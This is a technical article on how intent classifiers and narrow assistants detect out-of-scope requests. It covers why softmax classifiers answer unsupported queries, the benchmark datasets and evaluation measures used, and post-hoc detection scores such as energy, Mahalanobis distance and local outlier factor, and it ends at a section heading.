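# Detecting out-of-scope requests in narrow task models and assistants

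## What makes a request out of scope, and why a classifier answers it anyway

Out-of-scope detection means recognising when a request is outside what a language system can do, so that the system can decline instead of guessing. The problem arises whenever someone builds a model for one purpose and lets other people type into it.

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, illustrate the problem with a customer and a personal-finance assistant. The customer asks for an account balance, and the assistant recognises the request and handles it. The customer then asks for something the assistant does not support, and the assistant mistakes it for a supported request and gives an unrelated response. It correctly identifies a later unsupported request and declines it. The error is awkward because nothing crashes, and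 within the system the misread request looks like any other answered query.

Users will inevitably make out-of-scope requests, Larson and colleagues argue, because few know exactly what an assistant can do. Their collection of unsupported queries includes "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom", both reasonable requests to make of some assistants.

The *scope* of a model or assistant is the set of requests that its makers built or instructed it to handle. A request outside that set is *out of scope*, even if it looks ordinary. An *intent* is the action a user wants, written as one label from a fixed list. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) gives the example of "what's my balance?", which maps to the label "account balance". According to *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024), the assistant may then use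 the label to return a stored answer, run a preconfigured procedure or, in newer systems, choose the documents and tools that a language model uses to write its reply.

The model that picks the label is often a *small classifier*, usually a fine-tuned text encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, which turns a sentence into a row of numbers and assigns it one label from the list. A *large language model* (LLM) can do the same job from a prompt that describes the task. The system's *fallback* is what it does after it declines a request. It can tell the user that it cannot help, ask them to rephrase, or pass the request to a larger model or a person. In a simple example from *Fallback Actions*, a documentation page for the assistant-building toolkit Rasa, the developer sets a confidence level of 0.4 and names the action to run when the classifier's confidence is below that level.

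Scope depends on the list of tasks, so the same sentence can be in scope for one assistant and out of scope for another. The balance query in the finance example above is clearly in scope. But Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, removed "balance" from a banking classifier's list, so the classifier should refuse the same query in their tests. An agent that exceeds its permissions, say by moving money without authorisation, poses a different problem, because the request itself may be in scope.

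### Why a fixed list of labels leaves no room for "none of these"

A small classifier answers out-of-scope requests because of the arithmetic in its last layer. The encoder first turns the request into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. The last layer multiplies that vector by learned weights and produces one raw score for each of the K labels, o₁ to o_K. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

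p(label j) = exp(o_j) / (exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + … + exp(o_K))

The exponential in softmax makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the K results add up to one. The classifier outputs the label with the largest share. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) points out that softmax relies on the closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the K classes.

Suppose an assistant has three labels: balance, transfer and pay bill. A customer asks for a balance, and the raw scores are 4, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. A question about football then produces scores of −2, −5 and −6. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which haven't changed, so the probabilities are the same as before. Any hint in the low raw scores that no label fits is lost. A perfectly even split isn't a refusal either, since it means only that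 the classifier has no preference among its labels. With 77 labels, an even split gives each a probability of 1/77, about 1.3%, and the largest probability can't be lower than that.

Rodrigues and Vas divided the 150 intents of CLINC150, the dataset that Larson and colleagues published, between two imaginary apps with 75 intents each, and trained a RoBERTa classifier on one app only. It labelled 96.8% of that app's requests correctly and 0% of the other's, because its output layer had no way to produce the other app's labels. More training on the first app could not have changed that. The classifier's high accuracy on the first app's requests gave no indication that it would fail on every request meant for the other.

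A classifier is trained only to tell its labels apart, so nothing in training pushes it to learn what separates them from everything else. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cat-or-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the picture happens to contain features that distinguish cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with confidence. They also tested a version of this by training a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it dogs. The network's internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a standard measure of distance from the training examples distinguished dogs from the known classes barely better than chance.

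Adding a label for "anything else" helps a classifier catch only the kinds of out-of-scope input that its training examples cover. Li and colleagues added such a label to an image classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as training examples. The label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. An assistant's training examples can't cover every kind of out-of-scope request, since Arora and colleagues describe the universe of such queries as infinitely large.

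An LLM also applies softmax, but to the next fragment of text rather than to a fixed set of labels, so it can write "none of these" if the prompt allows it. Experiments are needed to tell whether it does so when it should.

### Four situations behind one confidence number

The usual fix is to keep the classifier but reject its answer when its largest probability is low. Under the rule Zhang and colleagues state, the classifier outputs the top label if its probability exceeds a threshold δ, and otherwise the request is treated as out of scope. The probability serves as a *detection score*, a number meant to indicate how much an input differs from the supported requests, with lower confidence indicating a greater difference. But several things affect confidence at once, and at least four situations call for different treatment.

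A request may be out of scope. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant that receives a request for meal vouchers. No label is right for this request, and the assistant should decline it.

A request can also be in scope but oddly phrased. CLINC150 contains the instruction "nuke all items on my todo list", which a to-do assistant should carry out. If a classifier's training examples came only from people who write "clear" or "delete", that wording would be *out of distribution*, meaning it comes from a different source than the training data.

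Sometimes a request is in scope and clearly worded, but the model still gets it wrong. For example, a customer asks when a bill is due, and an assistant that supports questions about both due dates and amounts replies with the amount.

Finally, a model may lack the information to answer an in-scope request. For example, a customer may ask a bank's help assistant about a fee when neither its training data nor its documents include the amount. Arora, Huang and He group unanswerable questions with unsupported requests. Operators are better off separating them, because the bank can add the missing amount to its documents, whereas a request for meal vouchers needs a different service.

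Out-of-scope and out-of-distribution are therefore separate properties, and an input can have either without the other. Some of Larson and colleagues' out-of-scope queries came from crowd workers who were trying to write for a supported intent but produced something that matched none. Those queries are out of scope even though they share a source with the training data. Some papers use the two terms differently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, reports that most researchers take "out-of-distribution" to mean an input whose correct label is missing from the list. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the inputs it gets right, so a mistake on a supported request counts as "out of model scope". *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier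 and colleagues, 2026) adopts that term for a runway detector and distinguishes between the conditions engineers designed a system for, the data they trained it on, and the inputs on which it is reliable.

A classifier's confidence can be low on in-scope inputs and high on out-of-scope ones. Li and colleagues distinguish doubt about which label fits from doubt about whether any label fits, and show that the usual scores measure only the former. ImageNet classifiers had justifiably low confidence on photographs that contained several objects, and confidence separated these in-scope photographs from out-of-scope images only slightly better than chance. Pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of the classes, received as much confidence as ordinary photographs. Across 14 models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of in-scope images, the confidence-based scores also accepted more than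 60% of out-of-scope images on average.

Li and colleagues also tested a text model, which they trained on a dataset called MultiNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, it accepted more than 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI, and they count this as a failure. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, and a RoBERTa classifier that Arora, Huang and He trained on MultiNLI labelled 80.4% of SNLI correctly, against 84.8% of MultiNLI. An operator would therefore probably want most of those SNLI examples accepted. Li and colleagues also tried QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. That is a different task, so the acceptance rate above 92% is a real failure.

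A detector can also err by rejecting unfamiliar inputs that the classifier handles well. Arora, Huang and He trained a classifier to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. It scored 93.8% on those and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses. Yet a detector that measured how unlikely each text was under a language model rated a Yelp review as more unusual than a film review in nearly 99 of 100 comparisons. Using that detector to filter out unusual inputs would have removed reviews that the classifier usually classified correctly. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes the same weakness in image systems, where leading detectors rely on surface changes and so can easily reject known classes in an unfamiliar style.

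### Near and far requests

Out-of-scope requests differ greatly in how hard they are to catch. A *far* out-of-scope request concerns an unrelated subject, such as asking a bank's assistant for an online TV show. A *near* one stays within the subject, such as asking for a banking service that the assistant doesn't offer. Someone who has found the bank's assistant seems more likely to make a near out-of-scope request than a far one.

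Zhang and colleagues compared how well classifiers detect out-of-scope requests that are near to the supported intents and ones that are far from them. For the near requests, they withheld five of 15 banking intents, choosing ones that resembled the remaining ten. They trained the classifiers on only five examples of each supported intent. At the best threshold, RoBERTa recognised 97.0% of the far requests and 78.4% of the near ones, with 83.8% accuracy on supported requests in both tests. Near requests were harder to detect because their confidence scores were close to those of supported requests or overlapped with them.

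On BANKING77, a set of banking queries with 77 intents, the same difficulty showed up as low accuracy on supported requests. When Zhang and colleagues withheld 27 intents, RoBERTa caught 83.1% of the near requests but correctly labeled only 43.0% of the supported ones. That second figure was 62.1% when the unsupported requests were far. The scoring rule counts a refused in-scope request as wrong, so a threshold strict enough to catch near requests lowers accuracy by also refusing supported ones.

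More training data alone does not solve this. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) used the full BANKING77 training set, with about 130 examples per intent, and withheld half the intents. Their baseline, a frozen encoder with a small trained layer on top, accepted a label only when its confidence was at least 0.9. It caught 42.5% of requests from the withheld intents.

Shared vocabulary cannot fully explain why a classifier confuses two intents, even when they use many of the same words, as questions about when a bill is due and how much it comes to do. Zhang and colleagues blanked out the five words that each confusable pair of intents shared most often, and most of the confusions remained. In one case, little was left of the query except a question about a day and some water-related item, but the classifier still labelled it as a question about the bill's balance, with a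 confidence of 0.84.

A detector can also miss out-of-scope requests when the labels divide a subject more finely than the model's features do. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) tested a detector built on a model's internal features and attributes its failure on CLINC150 to this mismatch. If the features hardly distinguish "bill due" from "bill balance", no threshold can reliably separate the two. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), which describes a platform for deployed virtual assistants, similarly singles out unsupported topics that overlap in meaning with supported ones as particularly hard.

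### The two costs

If the system misses an out-of-scope request, the user gets a wrong action or an irrelevant answer. The opposite error is refusing a request that the system supports. Guérin and colleagues describe these errors as a loss of safety and a loss of availability, respectively.

Larson and colleagues consider a wrong action worse than a fallback, because a fallback at least prompts the user to try again or explains what the assistant supports. That is reasonable when retrying is easy and likely to work. It is less convincing when a customer needs to block a stolen card and the assistant has refused the valid request three times. Raising the threshold reduces wrong actions but increases refusals, so the right setting depends on how much harm each does in the application.

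Besides avoiding mistakes, recognising out-of-scope requests helps developers decide what to build next, as Larson and colleagues mention, because developers can see which requests the system refused. They lose this information when the system files such a request under an intent it already supports.

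## Test sets and measures

To measure how often a system makes either error, researchers need requests labeled as supported or unsupported. Supported requests are easy to collect because writers can work from the list of intents. No such list exists for unsupported requests. Researchers can pay people to write them, remove some intents from an existing dataset and treat their queries as unsupported, or collect messages that people sent to a live chatbot. These methods suit classifiers with a fixed list of intents. General assistants that a prompt confines to one job have separate tests, such as OffTopicEval.

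### Writing unsupported requests: CLINC150

Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 with crowd workers paid $0.20 a task. Workers first wrote questions and commands that they would put to an artificial assistant on a given topic. The researchers grouped these into intents by hand, then collected more queries for each intent through rephrasing and scenario tasks. The dataset has 150 intents in 10 domains, with 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test queries per intent. A hundred training queries per intent is roughly what a team with a small budget could gather. The original paper did not name the dataset, and according to the dataset's repository, *oos eval*, other researchers began calling it CLINC150.

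Some of the 1,200 out-of-scope queries were workers' failed attempts to write for a supported intent. The rest came from prompts on topics found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries per prompt for variety. Only about 69% of the queries meant to be out-of-scope actually were. The others accidentally matched one of the 150 intents, so someone who knew the whole list had to check each query. The researchers used 1,000 out-of-scope queries for testing and 100 each for training and validation. They also kept each worker's in-scope queries within a single split, because a classifier could otherwise score well by learning how individual workers phrase things.

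Out-of-scope labels need checking again whenever the list of intents grows. In *Redwood*, Larson and Leach (2022) merged 13 datasets into a list of 451 intents, reviewed candidate out-of-scope queries against it, and discarded any that were in scope. They kept all 1,200 out-of-scope queries from CLINC150. Their list is three times as long as CLINC150's, so it probably covers some of those queries and the review missed them.

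### What the 2019 classifiers could do

Larson and colleagues tested three ways of detecting out-of-scope queries. The first adds a 151st label for these queries and trains the classifier on examples of them. The second treats a query as out of scope when the classifier's probability falls below a threshold. The third uses two stages, deciding whether a query is in scope and then choosing an intent if it is. They reported accuracy on in-scope queries and *OOS recall*, the share of out-of-scope queries that the system detects.

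| Scheme | Classifier | OOS training queries | In-scope accuracy | OOS recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label | BERT | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra label | BERT | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Extra label | Rasa | 250 | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| Threshold | BERT | none | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Two stages, fewer in-scope examples | BERT | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Two stages, Wikipedia sentences added | BERT | 250 | 96.0% | 40.4% |

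With an extra label for out-of-scope queries, BERT classified nearly all in-scope queries correctly but missed six in ten out-of-scope ones. Adding 150 more out-of-scope training examples raised recall considerably and gave Rasa the highest recall in the study. Halving the in-scope training data also raised recall for every classifier that used the extra label, presumably because out-of-scope examples then made up more of the training set.

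The training data for the two-stage scheme is imbalanced, with 15,000 in-scope queries and 250 out-of-scope ones. To reduce the imbalance, Larson and colleagues either cut the in-scope queries to 1,000 or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as out-of-scope examples. The Wikipedia sentences did little to improve BERT's results. An encyclopedia sentence differs from a request in style as well as subject, so a classifier can learn to reject it without learning which requests the assistant supports.

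Recall with a threshold was erratic: Rasa's was 31.2% on the full data, 1.0% with half the in-scope training data and 0.0% when the number of examples varied between intents. This may be because the researchers chose the threshold with the best validation score across all intents, counting out-of-scope as one more intent. Out-of-scope queries made up only 100 of the 3,100 validation queries and one of the 151 labels, so a threshold that caught none of them lowered the score very little. Zhang and colleagues instead chose the threshold that maximised the sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall, which gives the two equal weight. Their recall figures are therefore not directly comparable with those from 2019, even for the same kind of model.

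All of these figures are for classifiers from 2019. In 2025, Sali and Toraman's methods based on the LLM GPT-4o caught between 74.5% and 99.4% of out-of-scope queries in a different test built from CLINC150.

### Holding out intents

CLINC150 is a weaker test for a specialised assistant than for a general one. Zhang and colleagues read 100 of its out-of-scope queries and found that four concerned banking and none concerned credit cards, so nearly all of these queries are far out of scope for a bank's assistant. Larson and colleagues, however, describe their out-of-scope queries as often similar in topic to the supported ones. Both can be right, because the dataset's ten supported domains cover a large part of what people ask an assistant, while a bank's assistant covers only one domain.

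Researchers can obtain near requests without writing them by holding out intents. They remove some labels from a dataset, train the classifier on the rest, and count every query for a removed label as out of scope. The near requests in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Sali and Toraman came from such tests, although Zhang and colleagues picked BANKING77's 27 held-out intents at random, not for their resemblance to supported ones. Larson and colleagues had already objected that the removed classes form a few coherent groups, whereas real unsupported requests vary widely. A detector that does well on five held-out banking intents may therefore still fail on a request that nobody thought to make into an intent.

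Held-out tests also depend on clean boundaries between labels, which BANKING77 lacks. The dataset contains 13,083 customer queries, all about banking, and the paper that introduced it, *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), acknowledges that some of its intents partly overlap. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) looked for the resulting label errors in two ways. They used a classifier's predictions on queries it had not seen to estimate which labels were wrong, which flagged 965 of the 10,003 training queries. They also searched for pairs of queries with very similar meanings but different labels, which flagged 590. Allowing for overlap, the two methods flagged about 14% of the training set.

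That 14% is an estimate of possible errors, since Ying and Thomas had not yet checked the flagged queries by hand. The methods agreed on only 127 queries, and on the correct label for only 80 of those. Removing all the flagged queries raised a classifier's accuracy from 88.2% to 92.4%, but this is weak evidence that the labels were wrong. Difficult queries were removed from both the training and test folds, so accuracy would probably have risen even if every label had been correct.

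Their examples are more persuasive than the total. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" has the label "card_arrival", while "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" has the label "card_delivery_estimate". Zhang and colleagues kept "card_arrival" as a supported intent and held out "card_delivery_estimate". To get full marks, a classifier would have to answer the first question and refuse the second. Some of the errors on their BANKING77 test probably come from labels like these, and a better detector could remove them only by fitting the quirks of the dataset.

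Researchers have continued to use the original labels. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) mentions the criticism but keeps the labels so that its results remain comparable with earlier work. This is sensible for comparing models on ordinary classification, since all of them are tested on the same label errors, but it is riskier for out-of-scope detection. When a researcher holds out one of two supported intents to serve as out-of-scope, any query mislabeled between the two also gets the wrong scope label.

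Borrowing out-of-scope queries from a different dataset raises a similar problem. Larson and Leach found many intents that overlap across datasets, including requests for exchange rates, which both CLINC150 and BANKING77 cover. When they added a second weather intent from another dataset to CLINC150, BERT's accuracy on the original weather queries fell from 100% to 60%. Anyone using CLINC150 or BANKING77 as a source of out-of-scope queries for the other would first need to find and remove the shared intents.

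### Collecting messages from live chatbots

*HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) takes its test queries from the first messages that real users sent to three chatbots over 15 days. The bots served a mattress shop (SOFMattress), a seller of fitness supplements (Curekart) and an online gaming company (Powerplay11). Domain experts wrote the training queries after studying past messages. Each bot had only 328 to 600 training queries, covering between 21 and 59 intents.

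Unsupported requests made up 42% of the test messages for the mattress shop, 54% for the supplement seller and 72% for the gaming company. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, give about 68% for the gaming set. They count at most 57 intents where the original paper counts 59, so they may have used a slightly different version. The share was lower, at 10% to 27%, in the three in-house shopping datasets that Arora and colleagues used in their 2024 comparison of LLMs. They prepared those splits for the experiment, so the shares may not match live traffic.

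The classifiers did worse on this material than on crowdsourced queries, even when they only had to recognise supported requests. With the threshold set so low that they refused almost nothing, the best in-scope accuracy was 73.5% for the mattress shop, 84.0% for supplements and 66.5% for gaming. Systems of this kind scored above 90% on CLINC150. Slang, spelling mistakes and mixed languages in the messages contributed to the drop, as did the small, uneven training sets. The 2024 comparison gives two further reasons to doubt that crowdsourced sets represent real use: their queries do not come from deployed systems, and each query has exactly one intent.

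Real messages are harder to label, however. Annotators agreed on between 73.4% and 80.0% of them, and domain experts settled the rest. In the mattress data, for example, asking whether a 20% discount is available on instalment payments counts as a supported question about offers, but asking whether a customer gets a 20% discount during lockdown counts as out of scope. Because annotators who knew the intents disagreed on at least a fifth of the messages, a difference of two or three points between detectors is weak evidence that one is better.

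HINT3 also labels any message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out of scope. A customer who asks for a mattress price partly in Hindi is making a supported request, but HINT3 counts it as an error if the detector accepts it. This is reasonable if the chatbot can reply only in English, but misleading as a measure of how well the detector identifies supported tasks.

Overall accuracy is almost useless on data like these. The best systems scored in the low 70s, but a program that refused every message would score 72% on the gaming set. Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore also report Matthews correlation, which measures the association between predicted and true labels and gives no credit for always predicting the same label. The best values were between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 is perfect.

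### Recall, refusals and precision

OOS recall is easy to raise by refusing more, so it needs a companion figure. The *false-refusal rate* is the share of in-scope requests that the system wrongly treats as out of scope. It is one part of in-scope accuracy, since a supported request can go wrong either because the system refuses it or because the system picks the wrong intent:

in-scope accuracy = 1 − false-refusal rate − share given the wrong intent

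Sali and Toraman's results show why both figures are needed. Their small classifier, with a fixed threshold of 0.9, caught 56.0% of the held-out requests on CLINC150 and 81.7% to 86.3% on three in-house datasets. But its score on supported requests fell from 95.9 on CLINC150 to between 66.3 and 74.7 on the in-house datasets, which had only five to ten training examples per intent. The classifier probably had low confidence on most requests in those datasets, and so rejected many supported requests along with the unsupported ones.

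*Precision* is the share of refusals that are correct, meaning that the refused request really was out of scope. Unlike recall and the false-refusal rate, it depends on how many out-of-scope requests arrive. Suppose that N requests arrive and a share π of them are out of scope. With recall R, the system correctly refuses πN × R requests. The other (1 − π)N requests are in scope, and with false-refusal rate F it wrongly refuses (1 − π)N × F of them. Dividing the correct refusals by all refusals cancels N:

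precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

*F1* combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. Because F1 depends on precision, it also changes with π.

A hypothetical system catches 90% of out-of-scope requests (R = 0.90) and refuses 2% of in-scope ones (F = 0.02). In the table below, both rates stay fixed and only the traffic changes.

| Share of requests out of scope | Precision | F1 |
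|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.3% | 46.4% |
| 10% | 83.3% | 86.5% |
| 18.2%, as in CLINC150's test set | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| 72%, as in HINT3's gaming set | 99.1% | 94.4% |

A customer with a supported request has the same 2% chance of a refusal in every row, but the mix of refused requests changes. If staff take over whatever the system refuses, about seven in ten of the requests they receive would be ones the system could have handled when 1% of traffic is out of scope, compared with almost none when 72% is. An operator who knows R and F can calculate precision for its own traffic, but cannot safely carry over a precision or F1 figure from a published test set.

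The same formula helps in reading published results. Solved for F, it becomes

F = πR(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P)

For the CLINC150 banking tests described earlier, Zhang and colleagues report that RoBERTa's precision was 92.9% for far requests and 78.6% for near ones. The far test had 1,000 out-of-scope queries and the near test had 350, each alongside 500 in-scope queries. The reported results imply that RoBERTa wrongly refused about 15% of in-scope queries in both tests. With 1,000 out-of-scope queries in the near test, precision would have been about 91%, so most of the drop came from the near test having fewer out-of-scope queries. Recall also fell between the two tests, and the difference in test size does not explain that drop.

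RoBERTa's in-scope accuracy was 83.8% in both banking tests. By the same calculation, about 15 of the 16 points it lost came from refusing supported requests, so it rarely confused one supported intent with another. On BANKING77 with near requests, in-scope accuracy was 43.0% and the implied false-refusal rate is about 52%, which a bank would want to know. These rates are estimates because the published figures are averages over several runs.

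A system can get a high F1 despite handling supported requests poorly if most of the test requests are out of scope. Zaera and colleagues compared two LLM-based methods on HINT3's gaming set. The first caught 95.0% of out-of-scope messages but handled only 41.1% of supported ones correctly. The second caught 74.8% and handled 55.7% correctly. The first method still had the higher F1, 0.739 against 0.710, which they attribute to the large share of out-of-scope messages. They regard the first method's practical value as limited, which is fair for a chatbot meant to serve customers. Readers also need to check which F1 a paper reports, because some papers average it over every intent and others, such as Sali and Toraman's, give separate values for in-scope and out-of-scope requests.

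### Measures that need no threshold

Recall, the false-refusal rate and precision all depend on the threshold. To compare the detection scores themselves, researchers often use *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false-refusal rate as the threshold moves from refusing nothing to refusing everything. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-scope request gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen in-scope one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Larson and Leach report 0.921 for a small BERT-type classifier on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, so its confidence correctly ranked about 92% of the pairs made up of one out-of-scope and one in-scope request.

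The share of out-of-scope items in a test set does not affect AUROC. AUROC pairs each out-of-scope request with each supported one and measures the fraction of pairs that the detector ranks in the right order. Copying every out-of-scope query ten times would leave that fraction unchanged, but it would raise precision and F1 at any fixed threshold that catches some of those queries and wrongly refuses some supported ones. Replacing far out-of-scope requests with near ones, however, usually lowers AUROC.

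A high AUROC can hide a serious weakness, because the measure averages over thresholds that nobody would use. For example, a detector might score 90% of out-of-scope requests as more unusual than any supported request, but scatter the other 10% evenly among the supported ones. Its AUROC would be 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. But catching 95% of out-of-scope requests would require catching half of the scattered ones, and a threshold low enough to do that would also refuse half of all supported requests.

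*False positives at 95% recall*, or FPR95, reveals this weakness by fixing one rate and measuring the other. If out-of-scope is the positive class, FPR95 is the false-refusal rate at the threshold that catches 95% of out-of-scope requests. In the example, this rate is 50%. Many papers instead treat in-scope as the positive class. They set the threshold to accept 95% of in-scope inputs and report the share of out-of-scope inputs that are also accepted. Li and colleagues used this version and found that image classifiers accepted more than 60% of out-of-scope inputs. In the example, it would give only 9.5%, because only the scattered requests could be accepted and 95% of them would be. Two papers can therefore report very different FPR95 values for the same detector. Neither value counts supported requests that the system answers with the wrong intent, although risk–coverage curves do include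 these errors.

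## Scoring how unfamiliar a request looks to a trained classifier

A team can add out-of-scope detection to a working classifier without retraining it. The team computes a score from numbers the classifier already produces, then refuses any request whose score is beyond a threshold. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar text, calls such methods post-hoc, as opposed to methods that change the encoder's training.

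Some unfamiliarity scores use only the K label scores at the classifier's output. Others compare the vector that the encoder produces one step earlier with the vectors of the training requests. Papers differ on whether a higher score means a more or less familiar request. Here it always means a less familiar one.

### Scores from the label outputs

*Maximum softmax probability* (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced as a baseline, is the score behind the low-confidence rule described earlier. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, write the score as

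d(x) = 1 − max over j of p(label j)

One simple unfamiliarity score is one minus the classifier's highest softmax probability. It ranges from 0 to 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of labels, and needs only the classifier's output. It fails when the classifier gives an unsupported request a high probability for one label, which happens easily because softmax discards the overall level of the label scores.

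The *energy* score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps that level. It takes the same label scores o₁ to o_K but skips the division:

E(x) = −log(exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + … + exp(o_K))

The output can be any number, and it is low when at least one label score is large.

The three-label assistant described earlier gave a balance request the label scores 4, 1 and 0, and a top probability of 0.936. Suppose another request gets 1, −2 and −3. Each score is three lower, so the top probability is the same. The exponentials of the scores sum to 54.598 + 2.718 + 1 = 58.316 for the first request and 2.718 + 0.135 + 0.050 = 2.903 for the second. The energies are −log 58.316, or about −4.07, and −log 2.903, or about −1.07. No MSP threshold can separate the two requests, but an energy threshold of −2 accepts the first and refuses the second. Temperature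 scaling, a common refinement of MSP, divides all label scores by a constant before softmax. It would not help here, because the two requests would still get identical probabilities.

Liu and colleagues derive that the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest label score. In the example, the energies are −4.07 and −1.07. Adding the largest scores, 4 and 1 respectively, gives −0.07 in both cases, which removes the difference between the energies.

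Their experiments used images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave a CIFAR-10 test image a top probability of 1.0 and an image from SVHN, a set of house numbers, 0.99. The two images had energies of −11.19 and −7.11. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, switching from MSP to energy cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six test sets. Average AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and on pictures of textures it was lower for energy than for MSP, at 0.852 against 0.885.

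Training an ordinary classifier doesn't ensure that energy tracks how probable an input is under the training data, although Liu and colleagues argue that the two are aligned. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding 10 to every label score of a request lowers its energy by 10 without changing the loss. Energy works to the extent that networks give familiar inputs larger label scores, which they often do.

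Neither score helps detect an unsupported request that produces one large label score, as a request similar to a supported one can. *CORE* (2026), which compares detectors for image classifiers, describes this as a limit of all methods that use only the label scores.

### Distances from the training requests

The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the encoder's vector z for the new request. It also needs two things computed once from the training set: a centre μ_c for each intent, which is the average of that intent's vectors, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the training vectors spread around their centres in each direction. The score is the squared distance to the nearest centre, adjusted for that spread:

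d(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The score starts at 0 and has no upper limit. Adjusting for variance can change which request looks more unfamiliar. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and supported requests varied around their centres with a variance of 4 in the first and 0.04 in the second. A request 2 units from its nearest centre along the first direction scores 2² / 4 = 1. A request 1 unit away along the second scores 1² / 0.04 = 25. Plain distance would rank the first request as more unfamiliar, even though supported requests are often 2 units from their centre along the first direction and almost never 1 unit away along the second.

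The weak point is Σ, which is hard to estimate from a few examples. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, trained a RoBERTa classifier on five examples for each of the 12 intents in ROSTD, a set of assistant requests. The resulting 60 vectors can vary in at most 59 independent directions, but each has 768 dimensions, so Σ has no inverse. The standard substitute, a pseudoinverse, gives no weight to directions in which the sample did not vary, so a request could lie far from every centre in those directions without raising its score.

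AUROC was 0.850 with Σ estimated from the 60 vectors. When Talur and colleagues kept the same classifier but estimated Σ from about 30,000 requests, AUROC rose to 0.989, so the encoder had learned enough and the poor covariance estimate had lowered the score. A developer with only five examples per intent won't have 30,000 requests, so they use *shrinkage*, which replaces Σ with 0.9 Σ + 0.1 v I, where v is the average variance and I is the identity matrix. This adds a little variance in every direction and makes the matrix invertible. In the main five-example comparison, shrinkage raised AUROC on ROSTD from 0.851 to 0.944.

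*Nearest-neighbour distance* avoids the covariance matrix altogether. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, scale every vector to length one and measure the distance from the new request to its k-th closest training request:

d(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The output lies between 0 and 2. The method needs no intent labels and assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but the system has to store the training vectors and search them for each request. *CORE* describes another weakness, hubness. In high-dimensional spaces, a few training points are the nearest neighbours of disproportionately many others, so an unfamiliar input can appear close to the training data.

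One fixed distance may also suit some intents and not others. A gap of 0.3 is unremarkable in an intent whose training requests are about 0.3 apart, but large where they are 0.1 apart. The *local outlier factor* (LOF) corrects for this by comparing densities:

LOF(x) = average local density of x's k neighbours / local density of x

Local density is one divided by the average distance to the k nearest training points, with a lower limit on each distance so that near-duplicates do not inflate the density. A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 means the request's local density is about the same as its neighbours'. The same gap of 0.3 gives a LOF of about 1 in the first intent described above and about 3 in the second. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) applies LOF to the final-layer vectors of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Lin and Xu had proposed using LOF to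 find unknown intents in 2019.

Local outlier factor (LOF) fails when the encoder gives a supported and an unsupported request nearly the same vector. The unsupported request then lies inside a dense cluster and scores about 1, as a supported request would. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) mentions this feature collapse as a risk for both LOF and Mahalanobis detectors.

### Rebuilding a request from cluster centres

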